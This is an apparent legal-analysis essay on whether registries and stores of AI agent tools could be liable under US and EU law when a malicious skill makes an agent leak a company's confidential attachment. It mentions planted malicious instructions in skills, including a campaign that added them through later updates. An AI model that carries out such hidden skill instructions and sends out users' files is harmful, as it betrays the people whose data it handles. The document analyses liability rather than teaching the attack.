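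Edelson PC's brief for the players, *Plaintiffs-Appellees' Response Brief* (2026), compares the companies to the cashier's cage in a casino. It argues that they could leave every app in their stores and refuse only the illegal payments, which they could identify by checking private payment requests instead of published content. EPIC agrees, arguing that the companies took on these duties by acting as marketplaces. The two sides also disagree about *HomeAway v. Santa Monica*, in which the Ninth Circuit let a city penalise websites for processing bookings of unlicensed holiday homes. Apple replies that the websites could check addresses against a government list, and that a house, unlike an app, is not content.

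Apple's distinction is strong because the company can learn little from a payment request unless it knows what the chips do inside the app. Goldman is also sceptical of Davila's approach. In MediaPost's *Tech Platforms Can't Shake Suit Over Casino Apps*, he doubts that courts can separate publishing from the business model behind it. According to EPIC's list of filings, the Ninth Circuit had not ruled as of early September 2026.

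A victory for the players would do little to help the finance team. According to Apple, the players have given up any claim that it is liable merely for distributing the apps. A ruling based on payments would not cover a free skill, and even with a paid skill, the forwarded attachment caused the harm, not the purchase. A broad victory for Apple would matter more, because if selling digital content counts as publishing, a store that charges for skills would have the same protection as a free index.

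### A defence, not an immunity from suit

Even a host that Section 230 protects may have to spend heavily on lawyers. On 10 August 2026, in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. Meta had tried to appeal before the case ended, after a judge let claims about addictive social media go ahead. The court held that a company must normally wait until the case is over to bring such an appeal. Judges can still dismiss claims at the outset, and they can allow an early appeal, as Davila did.

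The digital rights lawyer Cope argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that the Ninth Circuit's ruling will hurt services without Meta's money and encourage them to remove users' speech. EPIC, which had supported the plaintiffs, presents the ruling as a setback for big technology companies in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). Both could be right, because OpenAI can afford a trial, but a registry without permanent staff might delist a tool, or close, over a lawsuit it would eventually have won.

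### The Amazon cases

Under product liability law in most states, a business that sells a defective product can be strictly liable for the injuries the product causes, even if someone else made it. Courts have disagreed for years about whether this rule applies to Amazon when an independent merchant sells through its website.

Three decisions favoured the injured customers. In *Oberdorf v. Amazon* (2019), a dog collar broke and the recoiling leash blinded a woman in one eye. Nobody could find the merchant. A panel of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, held that Amazon was a seller, partly because it could remove dangerous goods and was the only company the victim could reach. The full court later set that decision aside, and the parties settled before Pennsylvania's highest court could answer the question. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals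 court held Amazon strictly liable for a laptop battery that exploded, stressing that Amazon had stored it, taken payment and shipped it. In *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), another California court extended this liability to a hoverboard that the merchant, not Amazon, had shipped.

Other courts have relied on title, or legal ownership of the goods. In *Erie Insurance v. Amazon* (2019), which concerned a headlamp that started a house fire, the Fourth Circuit held that Amazon was not a seller under Maryland law because it had never owned the headlamp. The Texas Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), after a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control. Amazon had stored and shipped the goods in both cases, but not in *Oberdorf* or *Loomis*. Storage and delivery therefore mattered less than whether the state defined a seller by ownership or by control of the sale.

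The Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal regulator, based Amazon's responsibility on its control of the goods. In July 2024, it ruled that Amazon was a "distributor" of more than 400,000 items it had stored and shipped for merchants, including faulty carbon monoxide detectors. Its final order in January 2025 required Amazon to notify buyers and offer refunds. Amazon sued in March 2025 to overturn it. The remedy resembles the recall duties that Bouzoukas proposes for agent tools, but the Commission's powers cover consumer goods, and the Commission did not award damages to victims.

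Agnieszka McPeak, a law professor, argues in *Platform Immunity Redefined* (2021) for a narrower immunity that would let ordinary injury law apply to platforms that do more than host speech. The Amazon cases partly support her, because the courts in *Erie*, *Oberdorf* and *Bolger* held that Section 230 did not block claims against Amazon as a seller. But the Third Circuit panel in *Oberdorf* applied Section 230 to the claim that Amazon should have published better warnings.

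### Is a skill a product?

Some tool hosts control the transaction as fully as Amazon does. OpenAI decides which plug-ins to list, presents them to users and can remove them. A host that stores a skill's files and delivers copies also does something like Amazon's warehouse work. The official MCP Registry does neither, because it only points to code stored elsewhere. A test based on title hardly fits software, since authors usually license it and keep ownership. Courts that require a seller to have held title would probably reject a claim against a host for that reason alone.

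It is also unclear whether a skill counts as a product. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product law, an influential summary by lawyers and judges, defines products mainly as tangible goods but allows for other things that people distribute and use in similar ways. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that a mushroom guide was not a product, although readers who trusted it had needed liver transplants. The court distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments. It also suggested that software might be a product. A skill is written text, like the guide, but it seems closer to the charts because an agent carries out its instructions much as a computer runs a program.

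In recent rulings, courts have looked at the feature that caused the harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over defects in a chatbot app, but not over the ideas it expressed. Even if a skill is a product, strict product liability probably would not cover the finance team's loss, because it generally covers injury to people and damage to property, and a leaked invoice may cause only financial loss.

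Section 230 is a further obstacle to suing a tool store, one that Amazon's customers did not face. A claim about selling a dog collar need not concern anything Amazon published, because a collar is not information. The *Diep* judges held that the Toast Plus app was information provided by someone else, and a skill made of written instructions fits that description even better. A California court could accept that a tool store is a seller under *Bolger* and still dismiss the claim because the product was content.

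### Three versions of the invoice skill

Suppose first that the finance team found the skill free in an open index. Section 230 would very probably defeat a claim that the index should have checked it. The index took no payment and promised nothing, so there is no sale and no false statement to sue over. The team's best claim would be that the index knew the skill was malicious and failed to warn people, but an open index may have no record of who installed the skill.

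If the team bought the skill in a store that advertises its review, Section 230 would still probably bar a claim for careless review, and the store's terms might also limit it. A claim that the store lied about its review has a better chance under *Diep*, if the team can identify the false statement and show that it relied on it. Being a business would make the team's case harder, because one of the California laws in *Diep* protects only people who buy for personal or household purposes. The supplier whose attachment leaked never accepted the store's terms, but it never relied on the store's promises either.

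The host is most exposed if its own agent chose the skill and ran it. Goldman observes that Apple's role had ended by the time Toast Plus reached a user's device, whereas a company that runs the agent is still involved when the attachment is sent. The team could argue that a carefully designed agent would have asked before sending a confidential file to a stranger. That claim would concern the company's own product. The Ninth Circuit allowed a similar claim to proceed in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), about a Snapchat feature that allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. The company could add the safeguard without inspecting any skills, so the duty would not require monitoring.

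A claim based on the agent's choice of the skill is harder to make. The Ninth Circuit has treated automated recommendations as publishing when the tool behind them is neutral, whereas the Third Circuit held in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that a platform's recommendations can be its own speech. Running the skill goes beyond recommending it, but the team would still have to show that the agent was carelessly designed, overcome any limits in the terms of service, and persuade the court to award damages for a purely financial loss.

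## European liability rules and the case for exempting open-source registries

American law offers the finance team little if nobody can find the invoice skill's author. Under European law, from 9 December 2026, a store may have to pay for the harm a defective product causes if it cannot name anyone in the European Union who is responsible for the product. This rule gives some support to the premise that victims often cannot reach the tool author. But European law also exempts much open-source software, because its developers warned that liability could force free registries to close.

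### Software becomes a product

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a law from 1985 and counts software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products first supplied in the EU after 8 December 2026. Liability is strict, but an injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, as a skill that steals files surely does.

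Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, so remote MCP servers qualify. Information is not a product, and the Directive's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, give e-books and "the mere source code of software" as examples. A skill that consists only of written instructions is a hard case. It is text, but it does harm when an agent carries it out, and the recitals mention software's capacity to cause damage "through its execution".

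### Who pays when nobody can find the author

Article 8 of the Directive sets out who is liable, in this order:

1. The manufacturer, which for software means the developer. Anyone who presents a product as their own by putting their name or trademark on it also counts.
2. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative. If the EU has neither, a company that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch.
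3. If the victim cannot identify any of these in the EU, each distributor that fails to name one, or to name its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.
4. An online platform that only brings consumers and traders together, on the same one-month terms, but only if an average consumer would believe that the platform or someone under its control supplies the product.

This supports a narrow form of the premise about unreachable authors. A store apparently could not avoid liability by naming an author in Texas, because the Directive calls for someone established in the EU. But a store that names an author in Estonia is not liable as a distributor, even if that author has no money. For victims of insolvent companies, the Directive allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money.

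Vetting hardly affects a distributor's liability under these rules. A distributor that kept good records avoids liability even if it reviewed nothing, and a thorough review does not protect one that cannot name anyone responsible for the skill. The Directive therefore gives stores a strong reason to verify authors, the first duty Bouzoukas proposes, and much less reason to scan code.

Some stores may be higher on the list of liable parties than they expect. Docker builds and signs the servers that run on users' computers as a safety measure, but a court might therefore regard it as a manufacturer, which would make it one of the first companies a victim could sue. A store that is the first to supply a non-EU author's skill in the EU might count as the skill's importer.

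OpenAI and Anthropic also risk liability as manufacturers of the agents. A manufacturer is liable for a defective component if it authorised or consented to the component's integration into its product. A plug-in that OpenAI has reviewed and approved for ChatGPT looks like such a component. According to the recitals, however, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making integration technically possible or by recommending certain brands. Formal approval seems to go further than a recommendation, but a court could disagree.

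Where the Directive applies, "as is" terms are no defence, because companies cannot limit this liability by contract. A company also normally cannot avoid liability by showing that the skill was harmless when first listed, if the defect came from an update within the manufacturer's control. That would cover the skills.sh campaign, in which attackers added the malicious instructions later. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. These are strict-liability versions of the presumptions that IMDA's group discussed.

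### Why the invoice skill falls outside the Directive

The Directive covers death and injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data that is not used professionally. Only individuals count as injured parties, so a company cannot claim for its own losses.

A claim over the leaked attachment would fail almost every one of these conditions. The finance firm is a company, it used the data for business, and nobody destroyed or corrupted them. The recitals distinguish destroyed data from leaked data, and add that purely financial loss and privacy infringements do not trigger liability by themselves. Even if the skill had deleted every invoice, the firm would have no claim under the Directive. A person whose photo-sorting skill wiped the only copies of their family pictures would have a better chance of compensation.

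The finance team would have to rely on national contract or negligence law, which the Directive leaves in place. If the attachment contained personal data, such as the bank details of the supplier's staff, the people concerned might also claim compensation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. They would be more likely to sue the finance firm and the tool author than a host that never handled the attachment.

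### What ends a host's protection

The Digital Services Act, a European Union regulation on online intermediaries, also limits any claim against a host. Article 6 exempts a host from liability for information it stores at users' request, as long as it does not know that the information is illegal. In a claim for damages, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it has to quickly remove the material or block access to it.

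Notice therefore matters more in Europe than under Section 230. If the finance team sends the store a precise report on the day the supplier calls, and the store leaves the malicious skill up for a month, the store loses the exemption for harm the skill later causes. The team still needs a national law that makes the store liable, because losing the exemption does not create a claim.

A host can gain knowledge from its own investigations as well as from a notice. General awareness that some listings are malicious does not count as knowledge. A scanner's flag would rarely count either, because so many flags are false alarms, but a confirmed verdict of "malicious" probably would. Hosts might therefore be tempted not to investigate. Article 7 reduces this temptation, since a host does not lose its exemption solely because it searches for illegal material diligently and in good faith, though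 it must act on what it finds.

Article 8 of the Act bans any general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store or to look for signs of illegality. A national law requiring every registry to scan every tool for malware would probably violate that ban. Duties to identify authors, answer reports and warn users are easier to defend legally, much as they are in the United States.

### The Court of Justice narrows the exemption

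Since December 2025, three rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have made the exemption less dependable. The rulings concerned the older e-Commerce Directive, but *When Hosting Becomes Doing* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) explains that the Digital Services Act kept the directive's liability rules largely unchanged.

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), known as *Russmedia*, involved a Romanian marketplace where an unknown person posted a false advertisement offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour, but other sites had already copied it. The Court held that the marketplace had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publication and verify who was placing them. The hosting exemption did not excuse it from these privacy duties. Tool listings seldom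 contain anyone's sensitive data, so the direct effect on registries is small, but the ruling shows that a European court will require checks before publication when a separate law imposes that duty.

*Coyote* matters more to tool stores. Coyote System, a French driving app, was challenging a ban on relaying its users' warnings about certain roadside checks. In its *Judgment of the Court in Joined Cases C-188/24 and C-190/24* (2026), the CJEU held that a provider has control over information, and so loses the exemption, if its algorithm determines "under what conditions, how and in which order of priority" the information appears.

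Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling goes. *Zombie Formalism in Luxembourg* (FitzGerald, 2026) argues that, taken at face value, it "eviscerates" Europe's equivalent of Section 230. *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability* (Schmon, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that the ruling could unintentionally harm free expression. The law firm Dreyfus (2026) reads it more narrowly, suggesting that a provider may keep the exemption if its technical processing only helps people find information, but may lose it if its algorithm decides what to show in the provider's own interest.

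The narrower reading is more workable, because every large catalog has to put its entries in some order. The Digital Services Act's recitals lend it some support, since they state that a search function or personalised recommendations do not in themselves give a host specific knowledge of illegal content. But the decision in *Coyote* depended on control, and under the recitals either knowledge or control is enough to end the exemption.

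A German court has already applied the stricter approach. *Meta, Scam Ads and the Shrinking Scope of the Hosting Exemption* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) describes a September 2026 judgment from Frankfurt in favour of Finanzfluss, a financial education company whose name and logo scammers had used on Facebook and Instagram. Finanzfluss reported more than 250 infringements in one month and had to assign a full-time employee to the work. Meta removed the reported items, sometimes after weeks, but new ones appeared almost daily. Meta lost despite arguing that it was a neutral host. Honest tool authors could bring much the same complaint when attackers copy their skills under similar names.

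The third ruling concerns hosts that review what they carry. Italy's communications regulator had fined Google €750,000 over gambling videos by a YouTube creator with whom Google shared advertising revenue, according to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-421/24* (2026). Google had reviewed the creator's channel before agreeing to the partnership. The Court held that a host cannot use the exemption if such a partnership gives it knowledge or control of the content. MLex's *Google may be liable for YouTube gambling videos in Italy* (2026) adds that the Italian court must decide whether the review gave Google enough knowledge. A tool store that reviews authors' work and takes a share of their sales would be in a similar position.

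The official MCP Registry, which refuses to rank servers, is the host most likely to keep its exemption. OpenAI, which promotes some plug-ins over others, is at greater risk of losing it. A store that uses security scans to push risky tools down its list might be too. Article 7 protects good-faith efforts to detect illegal material, but a carelessly written tool is not necessarily illegal, and moving it down the list is still ranking by algorithm.

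### Is a tool registry a marketplace?

The Digital Services Act has extra rules for online platforms that let consumers make contracts at a distance with traders. An online platform stores information for its users and spreads it to the public at their request, which describes most tool registries. The other conditions are harder to meet. A consumer is a person acting outside their trade, so a company's finance team does not qualify. A trader acts for business purposes, which excludes many hobbyists. There must also be a contract. Buying a skill clearly creates one, but it is doubtful that installing a free skill does, although accepting the author's terms might be enough.

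OpenAI's directory probably fits when a business offers a plug-in to people who use ChatGPT at home. The official Registry probably doesn't, because it mainly supplies data to other catalogs and doesn't arrange transactions.

A platform that meets the definition must collect each trader's name, contact details, proof of identity and payment details before it lets them sell to EU consumers. It must try its best to check these details, and it must display some of them to users. If it learns that a product was illegal, it must tell every buyer from the previous six months whose contact details it has. These duties are already law, and they resemble the author checks and user notices that Bouzoukas proposes. They can also drive authors away. In February 2025, Apple removed apps from its EU stores when their developers had not declared whether they were traders.

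The Digital Services Act requires a platform to delete a trader's identity records six months after their relationship ends. Under the Product Liability Directive, a victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and whom to hold liable, and in most cases must sue within ten years of the product's release. A platform could therefore delete a tool author's details as the Act requires and later be liable because it cannot name the author. If the author has an EU importer or representative, keeping that name on file might avoid the problem.

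The hosting exemption also does not cover claims under consumer protection law when an average consumer would think that the platform supplies the product itself. Examples in the recitals include platforms that hide the trader's identity or sell under their own name. If ChatGPT picks a plug-in and runs it during a conversation, the user may not notice that another company wrote it. Clear labelling would reduce this risk at little cost.

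### The open-source objection

The main dispute about open-source registries concerned a different law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2022. The Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices, with fines for violations. It does not provide for damages, but under the Product Liability Directive a court presumes that a product is defective if it does not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage in question.

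In April 2023, the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit that runs PyPI, objected that the draft could make it financially responsible for any product containing Python code, although it earned nothing from those products. It warned that the potential costs could make it impossible to keep offering Python and PyPI in Europe. It wanted responsibility to rest with the companies that sell finished products to consumers.

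This is the strongest evidence against the premise that liability would improve vetting without shutting down the open registries. The prediction comes from an interested party, but it is plausible. PyPI charges nothing for public packages and has a small staff, and a large share of the world's software depends on its packages. Even if it kept operating, it could protect itself by refusing packages from unknown authors, which would exclude beginners and people who need to stay anonymous.

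The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE, 2023), a campaign group, doubted that liability alone would lead to more security and warned that the proposals would harm small and non-profit projects. It also criticised the proposed exemption for non-commercial software because much of the software people deploy would escape the rules. It raised the same objection to the Product Liability Directive. FSFE's concern for small projects is in tension with its objection to the exemption, since a wider exemption protects more volunteers but leaves more software uncovered.

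Lawmakers gave open-source groups most of what they wanted. OpenForum Europe (2023) welcomed "major improvements", above all a clarification that supplying open-source software is not a commercial activity if its makers do not monetise it. The European Union's *Recital 18* adds that how developers financed their work should not affect whether the activity counts as commercial. OSADL's *Does Open Source software fall under the requirements of the CRA?* (2026) notes that the Act separately protects registries in a passage on the "sole act of hosting" software on open repositories, including through package managers. Such hosting does not by itself amount to supplying a product on the market.

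The Act also created a category with lighter obligations for organisations that support open-source software without selling it. The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* defines a steward as a legal person that gives sustained support to specific open-source products intended for commercial use. Stewards need a cybersecurity policy, must cooperate with authorities and have some incident-reporting duties, but they do not face the Act's fines. The category fits the Python Software Foundation's work on the Python language better than its work on PyPI, because a registry of other people's packages does not support any specific product.

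The Product Liability Directive also excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and its recitals extend this to software on open repositories. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company rather than the volunteer who wrote the code is liable for any defect in it.

### What PyPI and npm do without being liable

Both registries fight malware, although neither has had to pay for the malicious packages it distributed. PyPI users can report a suspicious project from its page, and administrators can quarantine it to block installation while they investigate. In March 2024, PyPI suspended new accounts and new projects for several hours to halt a wave of malicious uploads. Amazon's cloud business paid for PyPI's first dedicated safety and security engineer.

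npm belongs to GitHub, and so to Microsoft. It removes malicious packages and publishes warnings that developers' software can check automatically. In September 2025, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud stole developers' passwords and used them to infect more packages. GitHub removed over 500 compromised packages, blocked uploads that showed signs of the same malware, and announced stricter login rules for authors.

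These efforts weaken the claim that hosts act only under the threat of damages, since reputation and donors' interests evidently have some effect. But GitHub announced the stricter login rules only after a large attack, though security specialists had recommended such measures for years. Liability might have led npm, whose owner can afford such measures, to adopt them sooner, but at PyPI it could have used up the money that pays for security work.

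### Which hosts are commercial?

A registry can be commercial even if it charges nothing, because the Product Liability Directive applies to anything a supplier provides as part of its business. Its recitals also treat software as commercial if users pay with personal data that the supplier uses for more than security, compatibility or interoperability. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act also counts paid enterprise editions and services that make money through the software as commercial.

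The official MCP Registry is probably non-commercial. It sells nothing and distributes only metadata, so it arguably supplies no software. Its backers Anthropic and Microsoft do benefit, because more tools make their agents more useful, but neither law treats a sponsor's indirect benefit as enough to make a free project commercial. A critic could still say that a registry with such backers is in effect a gatekeeper, which is a fair argument for asking them to pay for better checks.

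ClawHub is a more awkward case because it is free and a foundation supports the project behind it, but it also stores and delivers the skills, and Koi found hundreds of malicious ones there. The Directive's recitals presume that non-profit organisations supply open-source software outside a business context. If that presumption applies to ClawHub, the exemption meant for PyPI would also cover one of the marketplaces with the worst record of malicious tools.

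The free catalogs of Docker, GitHub, OpenAI and Anthropic are much more likely to be commercial, since they help to sell subscriptions and other services. It is uncertain whether skills written by volunteers are exempt in these catalogs, because the Directive excludes open-source software "developed or supplied" outside a commercial activity. A company could argue that a hobbyist's skill stays exempt even in the company's store because the hobbyist developed it for free. The recitals weaken that argument, because they withdraw the protection for open repositories when the supply is commercial.

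An exemption could also be based on size, as it already is in the Digital Services Act. Platforms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are normally exempt from the marketplace rules, but they lose that exemption if regulators designate them as very large, a status that starts at 45 million monthly users in the EU. A much lower threshold for agent tools, based on installs, would cover a popular free marketplace like ClawHub but not small volunteer indexes. It would also cover PyPI, so the duties would have to be ones that a registry with few staff can carry out, such as quarantining reported tools and warning the people who installed them.
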